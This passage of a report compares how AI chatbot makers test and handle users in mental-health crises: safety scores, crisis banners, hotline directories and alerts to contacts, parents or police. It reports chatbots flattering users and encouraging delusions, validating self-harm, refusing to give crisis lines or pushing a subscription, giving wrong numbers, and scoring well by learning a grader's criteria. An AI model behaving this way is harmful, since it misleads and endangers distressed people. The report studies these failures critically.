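|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The clinicians saw a clear improvement, but a smaller one than the automated test. In the first row, the share of replies that failed the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, while the clinicians found 39% fewer poor replies. The two comparisons use different older models, so the figures need not match. But OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so a model can raise its automated score by learning OpenAI's idea of a good reply, whether or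 not clinicians share it. The clinicians' judgments are therefore better evidence.

These scores are not firm evidence, because the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of verdicts. If each clinician called half the replies good at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and the reported agreement would be roughly halfway between chance and perfect. If each called 80% good at random, they would agree 68% of the time, only slightly less than 71%. OpenAI did not report what share of replies the clinicians called good, so it is unclear how far their agreement exceeded chance. A 92% score can't mean that 92% of replies were right by a standard all clinicians accept, since no such standard seems to exist.

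A month later, OpenAI reported that the new GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% on the mental health test, down from 94.4% for the October version of GPT-5, and 94.5% on emotional reliance, down from 98.6%.

Those results also suggest that OpenAI's decision in September 2025 to route users in acute distress to a reasoning model may not have helped all of them. On the mental health test, GPT-5-thinking scored 46.6%, compared with 25.1% for the standard model in August. By October the updated standard model scored 94.4%, so for a user with delusions the routing may have led to a worse answer. For suicidal intent, the reasoning model still scored higher, at 95.9% compared with 89.3%.

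These figures are now out of date. OpenAI's tests from September 2026 include conversations about self-harm in which no single message usually reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation and calm the situation. OpenAI runs these tests with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. It found that GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every set. Astra also did better on all six tests for users under 18, which include self-harm and emotional reliance, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats.

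### How Anthropic scores its replies

Anthropic's December 2025 tests took three forms. The single-turn test gave Claude one message that showed clear risk. The multi-turn test used whole conversations to check, among other things, whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. In the third, newer models continued real conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which older models had sometimes responded badly. This is harder because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

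| Appropriate responses | Single message | Whole conversation | Continuing an older conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The models' results are nearly the same in the first column, for single-turn tests, but differ widely in the other two. A developer that published only single-turn results would therefore make an older model look almost as safe as its successor.

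In September 2026 Anthropic reported multi-turn results for newer models both with and without the Claude app's system prompt:

| Whole conversations handled appropriately | In the Claude app | Without the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94% (± 7) | 60% (± 14) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 58% (± 14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90% (± 9) | 69% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90% (± 6) | 63% (± 10) |

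On single messages, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.3% of the time without the system prompt and every time with it. If 99.3% of replies were right, a conversation with ten replies would be entirely right 93% of the time, so accumulated errors can't explain the drop to 60% in conversations. The conversations must be harder or the standard for passing higher, and probably both, because the simulated user can reveal things gradually and the model has to behave appropriately throughout.

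A few paragraphs of instructions reduce the same model's failure rate from four in ten conversations to about one in sixteen, which is the most useful result in the table. People who talk to Claude through another company's product get that protection only if the company writes comparable instructions, as Anthropic encourages companies to do.

Comparisons between the models are much weaker. If the margins are 95% intervals, Anthropic probably tested Fable 5.1 on only about 50 conversations, which is too few to tell a 94% pass rate from a 100% one. A model that passed all 50 could still fail in about 6% of similar conversations.

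Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Fable 5.1 scored 60%, both without a system prompt, but Anthropic routinely updates its tests, so the two scores may reflect different conversations and grading. Anthropic did acknowledge in June 2026 that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in how they responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. The September figures also predate Anthropic's newest models, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

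### Why the scores of different companies can't be compared

Anthropic's 94% and OpenAI's 91% are not directly comparable because they come from different tests, with different questions and graders, and each company defined a pass for itself. OpenAI deliberately builds its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A company that keeps replacing solved cases with harder ones can score lower than one that doesn't, even if its chatbot is better. Anthropic grades whole conversations in its multi-turn test, while OpenAI's figures for October 2025 are percentages of individual replies. OpenAI runs its main tests without the product's safeguards, while Anthropic measured its 94% with the app's system prompt in place.

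Even one company's scores in the same category can change between reports. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* from October 2025 gives the August version of GPT-5 a score of 50.7% on emotional reliance. In November, OpenAI gave what appears to be the same version 68.8%. It warned in October that the tests were new and might change, and said in 2026 that readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards. The safest comparison is between models in the same table. Ranking companies requires giving every chatbot the same conversations and grading them in the same way, as outside testers do.

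Jones Bell and Richardson published Google's rules without test results, so their account shows what Google wants Gemini to do but not how often Gemini does it.

### Warmth and pushback

A reply to someone in distress has to be warm enough that they keep talking, but it also has to disagree with them when agreement would hurt. Training tends to favor warmth. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found in 2023 that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A model trained on such ratings learns to tell users what they want to hear, a tendency developers call sycophancy.

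Customers also push companies to make chatbots warmer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the more reserved GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that the company soon restored the old model for paying customers.

Anthropic uses two models to test a third for sycophancy. One plays a user in a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the third model, and the other grades the transcript, with some human checks. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. These figures are relative, so readers can't tell from them how often any model gave in.

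The results were much worse when the models continued older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5%, and Opus 4.5, the largest of the three, in 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference to training. It emphasized pushback in Haiku, but testers sometimes found the result excessive, so it reduced the tendency in Opus.

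The same model, Opus 4.5, responded appropriately in 91% of the continued conversations about suicide and other mental health struggles. Part of the gap between this result and the sycophancy result may come from how Anthropic chose the conversations. It did not select the sycophancy set for bad replies, so some of those conversations may have needed no correction. But the pattern is plausible, because a suicidal statement is an obvious reason to change course, while a delusion or an unhealthy attachment often grows through many small agreements. None of these looks alarming, so little in any one of them would prompt a model trained to be agreeable to stop.

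Making every model more like Haiku would not solve this, because users in distress need different responses. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts for the first time may close the app if the chatbot starts correcting them, but someone who has not slept for three days and thinks they have a mission needs it to disagree. A model has to distinguish between these users, which a general setting for warmth can't do.

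Too much sympathy can also weaken a referral. Anthropic's experts found that, while directing users to human support, Fable 5.1 sometimes agreed with their fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. It also implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. Before launch, Anthropic added language to the system prompt to steer Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even when users describe it that way. Anthropic reported that this partially mitigated the problems.

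## How do chatbots display crisis lines and other outside help?

A crisis banner can partly make up for a poor reply, such as one that omits a crisis line or agrees too readily that calling is frightening. It also lets the developer control which phone number appears, which matters because chatbots give wrong numbers surprisingly often.

### What the eight products show

Claude's banner appears when Anthropic's classifier flags a conversation, and it offers help by phone, text or chat. The conversation may be about the user, someone else at risk or a fictional character. Users in the US get 988 and Crisis Text Line, and Anthropic selects services for users elsewhere based on their location. Users can dismiss the banner, and ignoring it has no consequences for their account. Anthropic describes this system only for its own consumer app, so a company that builds a product on Claude probably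 has to supply its own banner.

Google's Gemini shows different help for a possible crisis than for milder trouble. Under the changes that Jones Bell and Richardson announced in April 2026, it shows a "Help is available" panel when a user may need information about mental health. If the conversation suggests a crisis involving suicide or self-harm, a "one-touch" card lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line, or open its website. The two levels are sensible because someone who can't sleep before an exam may find it absurd to be shown a suicide line, and then take the next panel less seriously.

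OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a small message, such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in", with one-click access to local crisis lines. Either what the user types or a page they view in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, can trigger it. Someone who reads about suicide in Atlas could see the message without having disclosed anything. This might reach people who would never tell a chatbot what is wrong, though some will dislike software checking what they read.

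Copilot and Character.AI stop the conversation. According to Microsoft (2026), when Copilot's classifiers find language that may indicate suicidal or self-harm intent, Copilot disengages and provides crisis resources, such as the 988 crisis line in the US. Stopping the conversation prevents a harmful reply, but if the line is busy, the user has nothing else on the screen.

In December 2024, Character.AI announced a pop-up that would direct users to the American suicide prevention line when it detected certain language about suicide or self-harm (Axios, *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024). Hepburn tested a later version, which offered Koko and the directory Find a Helpline, in *What Do AI Chatbots Have to Say for Themselves?*, an episode of a podcast about crisis care. Explicit suicidal language and the words "suicide" and "eating disorders" stopped the chat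 and brought up the pop-up, but "depression" and "self-harm" did not. The trigger looks like a list of keywords, though Character.AI has not disclosed how it works. When Hepburn hinted at not wanting to be here, the character expressed sympathy and offered to ask questions, but did not give a crisis line.

Documented banners are harder to find for the other three. In Common Sense Media's January 2026 assessment, Grok directed users to help only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that its products are designed to connect people to support when they write about suicide, but it did not describe a banner. Replika's four-sentence help page for people in crisis tells them to exit the app and call emergency services or look for a trusted hotline, but it lists no phone numbers, so they have to search for one first.

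| Product | What triggers it | What it offers | How it determines the country | How long it stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Suicide or self-harm, including in fiction or concern for others | Phone, text, chat, safety plan | User's location | Until dismissed; does not reappear for about two hours |
| Gemini | Possible crisis (card); other mental health needs (panel) | Card: phone, text, chat, website | Unclear for the card | Card: rest of the conversation |
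| ChatGPT | Signs of distress in typed text or pages viewed in Atlas | One-click local crisis lines | User's location | Unclear |
| Copilot | Language suggesting suicidal or self-harm intent | Crisis resources, such as 988 | Unclear | Unclear; Copilot leaves the conversation |
| Character.AI | Explicit suicidal language, some keywords | Koko, Find a Helpline | Unclear | Unclear; the chat stops |
| Meta AI | Requests for help, in a test | Crisis lines in the reply | Can identify the user's location | Only in the reply |
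| Grok | The most explicit mentions of self-harm | A link or numbers in the reply | User has to supply it | Only in the reply |
| Replika | High-risk language, according to the company | Crisis lines in the reply | Unclear | Only in the reply |

### How long help stays on the screen

After Claude's banner appears, it does not appear again for about two hours. The gap keeps users from seeing it after every message and learning to ignore it. But the classifier also flags fiction, so a user could dismiss the banner while writing a sad story, then disclose their own suicidal thoughts an hour later and not see it. Anthropic does not mention any exception for a more serious message. Claude's reply should still suggest human help, and the directory remains available on its own website to people who know about it.

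Google keeps the option to reach help visible for the rest of the conversation. This is better for someone who needs twenty minutes to decide whether to use it, although it presumably disappears if they open a new chat. In either product, a small button that stayed after the user dismissed the full banner would avoid most of the annoyance.

Claude's banner can also lead to Koko's safety-planning tool, which gives people who don't want to talk to anyone another option. Besides the usual parts of a safety plan, the tool covers ways to make the user's surroundings safer. It takes about five minutes, requires no account and works in nine languages. Koko does not see the user's Claude conversations.

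Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they feel steadier, but the banner appears when a conversation suggests they are in distress. That timing is a little awkward, though many people the classifier flags will not be in acute danger, and even someone who is may find a form easier than a phone call. Koko has tested other short online exercises in randomized trials. Anthropic does not seem to have published how many Claude users open or finish the safety plan.

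### How a directory of crisis lines stays accurate

The crisis line numbers in ChatGPT and Claude come from ThroughLine, the company behind Find a Helpline. ThroughLine also has partnerships with Character.AI and with Inflection AI's chatbot, Pi. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) describes Pi's local referrals. ThroughLine lists about 1,300 services under 23 topics, including suicidal thoughts, domestic violence, gambling and dementia. Depending on the service, people can get in touch by phone, text message, online chat or WhatsApp.

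ThroughLine lists a service in its directory only if it is free, confidential, available without an appointment and answered by a human. It assesses candidates in nine stages and includes those that pass at least the seventh. Its staff regularly get details directly from the crisis lines. They also check that selected phone numbers, text numbers and links work, audit the data by country and topic, and make corrections every day. "Selected" suggests that they do not test every number, so a line could change its number or close without ThroughLine noticing at once.

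ThroughLine's *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* reports that half the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date. The company sells an alternative to these websites, so the figure deserves some caution, but a page that nobody maintains could easily become outdated.

ThroughLine covers 178 countries, according to its *For Trust & Safety Teams*, but it estimates that only a quarter of countries with fewer than a million people have a crisis line. Up to 52 countries have legal restrictions on suicide, which can also prevent lines from operating. Where no line operates, a chatbot needs to refer users elsewhere, such as to a doctor or a trusted relative.

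Verification establishes that a service is real and active, but not how quickly or how well its staff answer. ThroughLine asks services to agree to standards of care, such as not judging callers, but that agreement is weaker evidence of good care than listening to calls or asking callers whether they got help.

Several chatbots depend on the same directory, so a single error or correction there can affect all of them. ThroughLine estimates that a company can add its ready-made search page or panel within 48 hours, although a custom connection takes longer. Since this takes so little work, large developers have little excuse for relying on the model to supply a crisis line number.

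### Why a model can write the wrong number

A language model writes a phone number the way it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. It doesn't look the number up unless it searches the web or consults a directory. A well-known number such as 988 appears so often in training data that the model will usually reproduce it correctly. For a small crisis line in another country, the model may produce a plausible number that doesn't reach anyone.

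Training data also contains outdated numbers. The American line used its old ten-digit number for more than 17 years, so many web pages still list it. ChatGPT's voice mode gave Hepburn this number, which still connects to 988 but is much harder to remember. A model that doesn't account for the user's location will also tend to give American numbers, because English-language text about suicide prevention is full of them.

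Outside tests have found many cases of chatbots giving wrong or unsuitable crisis numbers. Futurism posed as a suicidal customer to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which often recommended a hotline but frequently gave the wrong phone number. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested 29 chatbots, five of them general-purpose models. Scienceline reports that 23 suggested emergency care, but 18 of those at first gave numbers for unsuitable services. The university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* names getting the correct emergency number as the biggest problem.

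Developers can reduce these errors by training the model on a few fixed referrals. In August 2025, OpenAI had ChatGPT refer Americans to 988, people in the UK to Samaritans and everyone else to Find a Helpline. But users in most of the world then had to open a website and find a service themselves. OpenAI has since added local lines from a directory, which removes that step. Web search can also help, but it may turn up one of the outdated pages.

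### The same request from London

In December 2025, The Verge published Hart's *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, a simple test of location errors. Hart's messages, sent to several chatbots from London, directly described struggling and having thoughts of self-harm and asked for a crisis line number.

| Chatbot | First response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gemini | Correct UK crisis lines | The numbers changed correctly when Hart simulated being in other countries |
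| Claude, Character.AI, DeepSeek | US crisis lines, in some cases with a few international numbers or a question about location | Suitable lines once Hart gave a UK location |
| Meta AI | Refusal | US numbers, including some for Florida, when Hart removed the mention of self-harm |
| Grok | Refusal, with a referral to the International Association for Suicide Prevention | A useful answer once it had the location |
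| Replika | Ignored the disclosure and chatted about its own name | UK crisis lines after Hart repeated the request |

Lack of location data does not explain all the errors, because Claude and Meta AI gave American numbers even though both could identify Hart's location when asked. Grok and DeepSeek responded that they had no access to Hart's location, so they should have asked for it before giving a number. Grok also sometimes refused to answer and encouraged Hart to pay for a subscription, even though Hart had barely used it, which could keep a suicidal person from getting a crisis line's number.

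Mental health apps did no better. Earkick and Therachat gave only American numbers. Ash gave 988, the American crisis line, in its reply while a pop-up offered the correct local services, leaving a frightened user no way to know which to trust.

Meta called its chatbot's refusal a technical glitch and said it had fixed the problem. The same request then produced local help. Replika's chief executive, Dmytro Klochko, told Hart that the app has safeguards that guide users toward crisis lines when it detects high-risk language, but he did not comment on the failed exchange. Character.AI promised more changes outside the US in the coming months. Ash's maker thought Hart had seen an earlier version. Earkick said its web app gives American contacts when it doesn't have the user's location. xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek did not comment.

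The experts Hart consulted worried most about obstacles to reaching help. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford and the mental health company Wayhaven, said that people in acute distress who are given a wrong number may be unable to find the right one, and may give up or take the error as proof that their situation is hopeless. She recommended a short list of local services with links for calling, texting or chatting. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association considered displaying a number a rather passive response, and wanted chatbots to reach people before they needed a crisis line. Pooja Saini, a professor of suicide prevention in Liverpool, thought chatbots could be very useful for finding services if they asked a couple of questions first.

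These are informed opinions, since Hart's test did not measure whether anyone gave up. The test was also small, and its prompt was unusually easy. Failing it is hard to excuse, but a chatbot that passes could still miss the many people in crisis who will not ask for a number.

### What has changed since December 2025

Anthropic announced Claude's banner within days of The Verge's article, so Hart probably saw only Claude's written replies. In Common Sense Media's tests in early 2026, Claude displayed a panel that let users call or text 988 without leaving the app. Google introduced Gemini's one-touch card that April. By May, ChatGPT had localized crisis lines, and OpenAI was adding an optional alert to someone the user trusts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

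Nobody seems to have repeated the London test on all these products, so it is uncertain whether each one now gives users outside the US the right number. Claude and ChatGPT have probably improved the most, because their banners no longer depend on the model to choose the service. There is little evidence of a comparable change in Grok or Replika.

More referrals also mean more work for the people who answer crisis lines. Google's charitable arm has pledged $30 million over three years to help crisis lines around the world expand. Google is also helping ReflexAI, which makes training simulations, prepare the lines' staff and volunteers.

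### Voice mode

In Hepburn's test, ChatGPT's voice mode did worse than typed chat. It gave no crisis line in response to a vague hint of suicidal thoughts. When Hepburn explicitly stated an intention to die, it recommended contacting a crisis hotline but didn't name one. Typed chat provided 988 immediately. According to *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, OpenAI explained that both modes used GPT-4o but might respond differently to the same question. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so the current voice mode may be better.

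OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft describe these features without saying whether they work in voice mode. Showing them on the screen during a voice conversation would not be enough, because the user's phone may be in a pocket or across the room. If the chatbot reads out a number, the user has to remember it or write it down. It is probably best for the chatbot to mention the crisis line briefly aloud and keep a button on the screen that calls it.

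### Counting the actions

The number of actions a user takes between disclosing distress and making a call is a rough measure of friction. This example compares Claude's panel, as Common Sense Media saw it, with the Character.AI pop-up in Hepburn's test. It assumes a US user who is on a phone and wants to call. Hepburn reported only that reaching either service took several clicks, so the later steps for Character.AI are an estimate.

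| Action | Claude | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tap the option to call 988 | Tap the pop-up |
| 2 | Confirm the call | Choose Find a Helpline |
| 3 | | Choose a crisis line |
| 4 | | Tap its phone number |
| 5 | | Confirm the call |

If one person in ten gave up at each action, 81% of Claude's users would place the call, compared with 59% of Character.AI's. The real rates are unknown and surely vary by action, since confirming a call to a stranger is probably harder than opening a pop-up. But the extra actions on Character.AI also involve choices. The first service on its list was Koko, which Character.AI described as a support AI, so someone who tapped the first option would have reached another automated system.

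Claude's advantage shrinks outside the US, where Anthropic sends users to its edition of the Find a Helpline directory. They have to open the directory, choose a service, tap the number and confirm the call. Under the same assumption, 66% of users would complete all four actions. A user at a computer may have to pick up a phone and dial, unless the service offers online chat.

Users who contact a crisis line from a chatbot may have to wait, and then they have to explain everything again, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sends conversations to crisis lines. This protects people who confided in a chatbot because it was private. Both companies suggest opening words for nervous callers, and OpenAI's are "I've never done this before. Can you help?" The chatbot could also offer to summarize what the user has written in two or three sentences, which they could edit and then read aloud or paste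 into a text message.

That would not help people who don't want to leave the chat. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists handoffs among the problems companies have yet to solve, especially for users who prefer talking to AI.

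## When does a chatbot company alert another person?

Crisis banners leave it to the user to contact a crisis line. For some users, OpenAI and Meta also have people review conversations that software has flagged, and the company notifies a friend or parent if the danger looks serious. An alert can bring help to someone who would never have called a crisis line, but it also reveals something they may have told only the chatbot.

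### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact in May 2026. An adult who uses ChatGPT can name one other adult, such as a friend or relative, for OpenAI to notify in a crisis. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the help page for the feature, describes most of the process:

1. The user opens the settings and enters the contact's email address. OpenAI recommends adding a phone number.
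2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't answer, OpenAI tells the user, who can choose someone else.
3. If automated systems later find signs of a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests opening words.
4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the conversation. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
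5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app.

In its sample message, OpenAI tells the contact that the user discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern." It asks the contact to reach out to the user, links to advice and acknowledges that its system may have misread the conversation. The message does not quote anything the user wrote.

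The warning in step 3 may do more good than the alert. A user who knows that a friend may soon hear from OpenAI has a reason to write to the friend first, and has the words ready. The warning also protects privacy, because OpenAI promises that no reviewer will see the conversation and no alert will go out unless the user has been warned. That promise presumably covers only this feature, since OpenAI's reviewers also read conversations for other reasons, such as threats of violence.

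Unlike the chatbot, a contact can stay with the person while they call. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests offering to call or text a crisis line together, which would make it a warm handoff. It also tells contacts to ask plainly about suicide, avoid guilt and agree on a time to talk again. It says they may open with something general, such as that the person hasn't seemed like themselves lately. This advice is less convincing because the user already knows that an alert may have gone out, so a vague opening could come across as a pretense.

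Trusted Contact has gaps even for people who set it up. It works only on personal accounts, so if a student confides in ChatGPT through a university account, the feature won't alert anyone. OpenAI's launch announcement referred to self-harm, while the current help page refers only to suicide. Neither mentions psychosis, although a relative might be better placed than a crisis line to notice that someone has stopped sleeping.

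### Setting it up in time

In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) looked at how users find out about Trusted Contact. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never seen a prompt to set up the feature, and neither had Chatterjee's editor or several other users. A colleague who was new to ChatGPT then created an account, and nothing in the sign-up process mentioned it. When the colleague asked about Trusted Contact, ChatGPT suggested it might be a feature of another app, and corrected itself only when Chatterjee insisted.

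The colleague seems to have been using voice mode, where Trusted Contact did not yet work, and this may partly explain the wrong answer. A few journalists are a small sample, but the process of creating an account is much the same for everyone, so even one new account is decent evidence that OpenAI was not offering the feature during sign-up.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone writes about suicidal thoughts. That will be too late for many users, because they would have to find the setting, choose somebody and wait up to a week for that person to accept. The invitation might still help, because a friend who receives one may ask what is going on.

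Someone in crisis may also be unable to ask. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, tried the setup and found it simple, but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, said that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. Such a person is unlikely to ask a friend to take on a new responsibility. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR in August that a friend's refusal could cause further stress.

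The feature suits people who have been suicidal before and are well now. Members of Now Matters Now's peer support groups said in focus groups that they would like to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Wilcox would ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do this with one optional screen at sign-up, much as a doctor's office asks new patients for an emergency contact.

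OpenAI has not said how many people use Trusted Contact. Raila told NPR only that it had seen "good adoption." OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) is equally vague about parental controls, reporting "encouraging engagement from families." For Trusted Contact, the most useful number would be the share of users with signs of suicidal intent who already had a contact in place.

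### The people who read flagged conversations

Human review filters out some false alarms, but it takes time and staff. By the earlier estimate, about 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them had a trusted contact and each triggered one review, OpenAI would have 18,000 reviews a week, or about 107 an hour. At ten minutes per review, it would need about 18 reviewers on duty day and night, or roughly 75 full-time employees. If half of all flags were false, it would need twice as many.

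These inputs are invented, but they show that wider uptake could be a problem for OpenAI. At 10% uptake, the same arithmetic gives 750 employees before counting false flags. Pulitzer Center has already described a tiny team that can't keep up with the conversations it has to read. OpenAI has published its one-hour target but not how often it meets that target.

An alert sent within the hour may still go unread if the contact is asleep, so OpenAI is right to tell users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

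OpenAI describes human review in most detail for cases of possible violence. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers consider the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. This context can distinguish a novelist from someone in danger, but it also means a stranger may read much more than the sentence the classifier flagged.

### Alerts to parents

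Parents could receive alerts from ChatGPT about seven months before adults could name a contact. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the alerts in September 2025 for parents who link their account to their teenager's. The process resembles Trusted Contact: a classifier flags a conversation, trained people review it, and the parent gets a brief notification without a transcript. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but said this was better than staying silent.

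OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that alerts now cover signs of disordered eating as well as self-harm. Parents can also be alerted when OpenAI has deactivated a teenager's account over conversations about violence. Alerts are on by default once the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked. The page does not mention warning the teenager before alerting a parent. If that doesn't happen, teenagers don't get the chance adults have to tell the other person themselves first.

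Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI notifies the parent but sends no further safety alerts. The link also ends when OpenAI identifies the user as 18, even if its age prediction is wrong. New adults then have to set up Trusted Contact from scratch, just as many of them are leaving home. OpenAI could prevent this gap in alerts by asking both people whether the parent should become the trusted contact.

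Many families will never link accounts. Axios expected that teenagers would be hard to persuade. Kate O'Loughlin, who runs the children's media company SuperAwesome, complained to Axios that platforms tend to leave monitoring entirely to parents. Families that do link accounts probably already talk to each other, and their teenagers may need the alerts least.

In July 2026, Meta added alerts for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (Meta, 2026) describes a dedicated AI system that looks for clear references to self-harm, including subtle ones. A person checks every flagged chat, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The alerts began in the US, UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. The Next Web (2026) reported that the alerts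 include advice on how to raise the subject but not the teenager's exact message.

Meta had sounded more cautious earlier in the year, when it announced alerts to parents of teenagers who repeatedly search Instagram for terms related to suicide. It said that sending too many notifications could make them less useful, according to PBS's *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens repeatedly search for terms*. The two positions are compatible, because a search is weaker evidence than a statement about oneself. But after two false alarms, a parent may respond less urgently to the next alert from either system.

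Google does not seem to send distress alerts of its own. It emails parents when a supervised child first activates Gemini, and children under 13 need a parent's permission to activate it. Other companies sell distress alerts for Gemini. Bark's *Gemini Monitoring for Families and Schools is Here* (2026) advertises alerts about depression, suicide, sexual content and other concerns in what children type to Gemini on a computer, if Bark's browser extension is installed. Comparable alerts are hard to find for Copilot, Grok and Replika.

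### Police and emergency services

Companies differ most on whether to send strangers to a user's door.

| Developer | Alert to someone the user knows | Emergency services or police, when the user is the one at risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A contact the user chose, or a linked parent | Not for self-harm, as of August 2025; considered later for teenagers whose parents it can't reach |
| Meta | A supervising parent | In development for Meta AI, for adults and teenagers |
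| Anthropic | None described | May disclose user data in an emergency |
| Google | None found | General policy permits disclosure to prevent a death |

OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. It does notify the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. When it announced parental controls a month later, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager whose life was in danger and whose parents it couldn't reach. It does not appear to have published the result.

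Anthropic has internal procedures for safety concerns that reach it from outside its own detection systems, such as a report from another person, and its staff assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. Anthropic does not disclose what its staff do next, so someone who reports a worrying chat can't know whether anything will follow. A separate exception allows Anthropic to give out user data in an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. In its report on government requests, Anthropic says it normally notifies users whose data an authority has requested, but may not do so in such an emergency.

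Meta has the most experience alerting emergency services. In 2025 it made more than 19,000 referrals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, up from the yearly figure of around 3,500 that Mark Zuckerberg gave in 2018. It now plans to do the same for conversations with Meta AI, but the evidence that these referrals work has not grown as much as their number. Ian Barnett and John Torous criticized Facebook in 2019 for sharing too little about the system's accuracy and outcomes. Meta's latest announcement includes only the number of referrals, not how many of those people were in danger or how they felt about the visit from emergency services.

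A police visit can frighten someone who is already in distress, and in some cases officers have injured or killed the person they came to check on. Crisis lines therefore treat police visits as a last resort. The 988 Lifeline has said that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to emergency dispatch. Its counselors can first talk with the caller about other ways to stay safe, which a reviewer who only reads a transcript can't do.

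Futurism raised two practical questions in 2025: how OpenAI would find a user's precise location, and how it would stop hoaxers from impersonating someone to send armed police to that person's home. The questions were about threats to others, but they apply equally to suicide.

If a company sets its threshold for alerting someone too high, its reviewers can notice a danger and still alert nobody. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a plaintiffs' law firm, describes a case that involved harm to others. About a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed a user's activity before a shooting in Canada in which eight people died. Some of them wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI later said that the activity had not met its threshold, and argued that referring users too often could distress young people if officers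 arrived unannounced.

### Do alerts do more good than harm?

OpenAI bases Trusted Contact on the finding that social connection protects people from suicide. That finding is well supported, but it doesn't show that an automated message creates connection. The closest evidence is a trial by Cheryl King and colleagues of 448 adolescents hospitalized for suicide risk. Half nominated adults to support them, and staff trained those adults and phoned them weekly for three months. The first results, in 2009, were modest. But 11 to 14 years later, the researchers checked death records and found 2 deaths in the group with nominated adults and 13 in the group with usual care. The numbers are small and include all causes of death. The adults also got far more help than a text message and a link, so OpenAI could apply the trial's approach by preparing contacts when they accept the role instead of during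 an emergency.

Alerts matter most for people who have told only the chatbot. The woman in NPR's story was one of them. Her mother believes that without ChatGPT, more of her distress would have shown in her relationships. An alert might have made someone close to her aware of it, but only if she had first nominated one of the people she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from. This is another reason to offer the feature early, before users have anything to hide.

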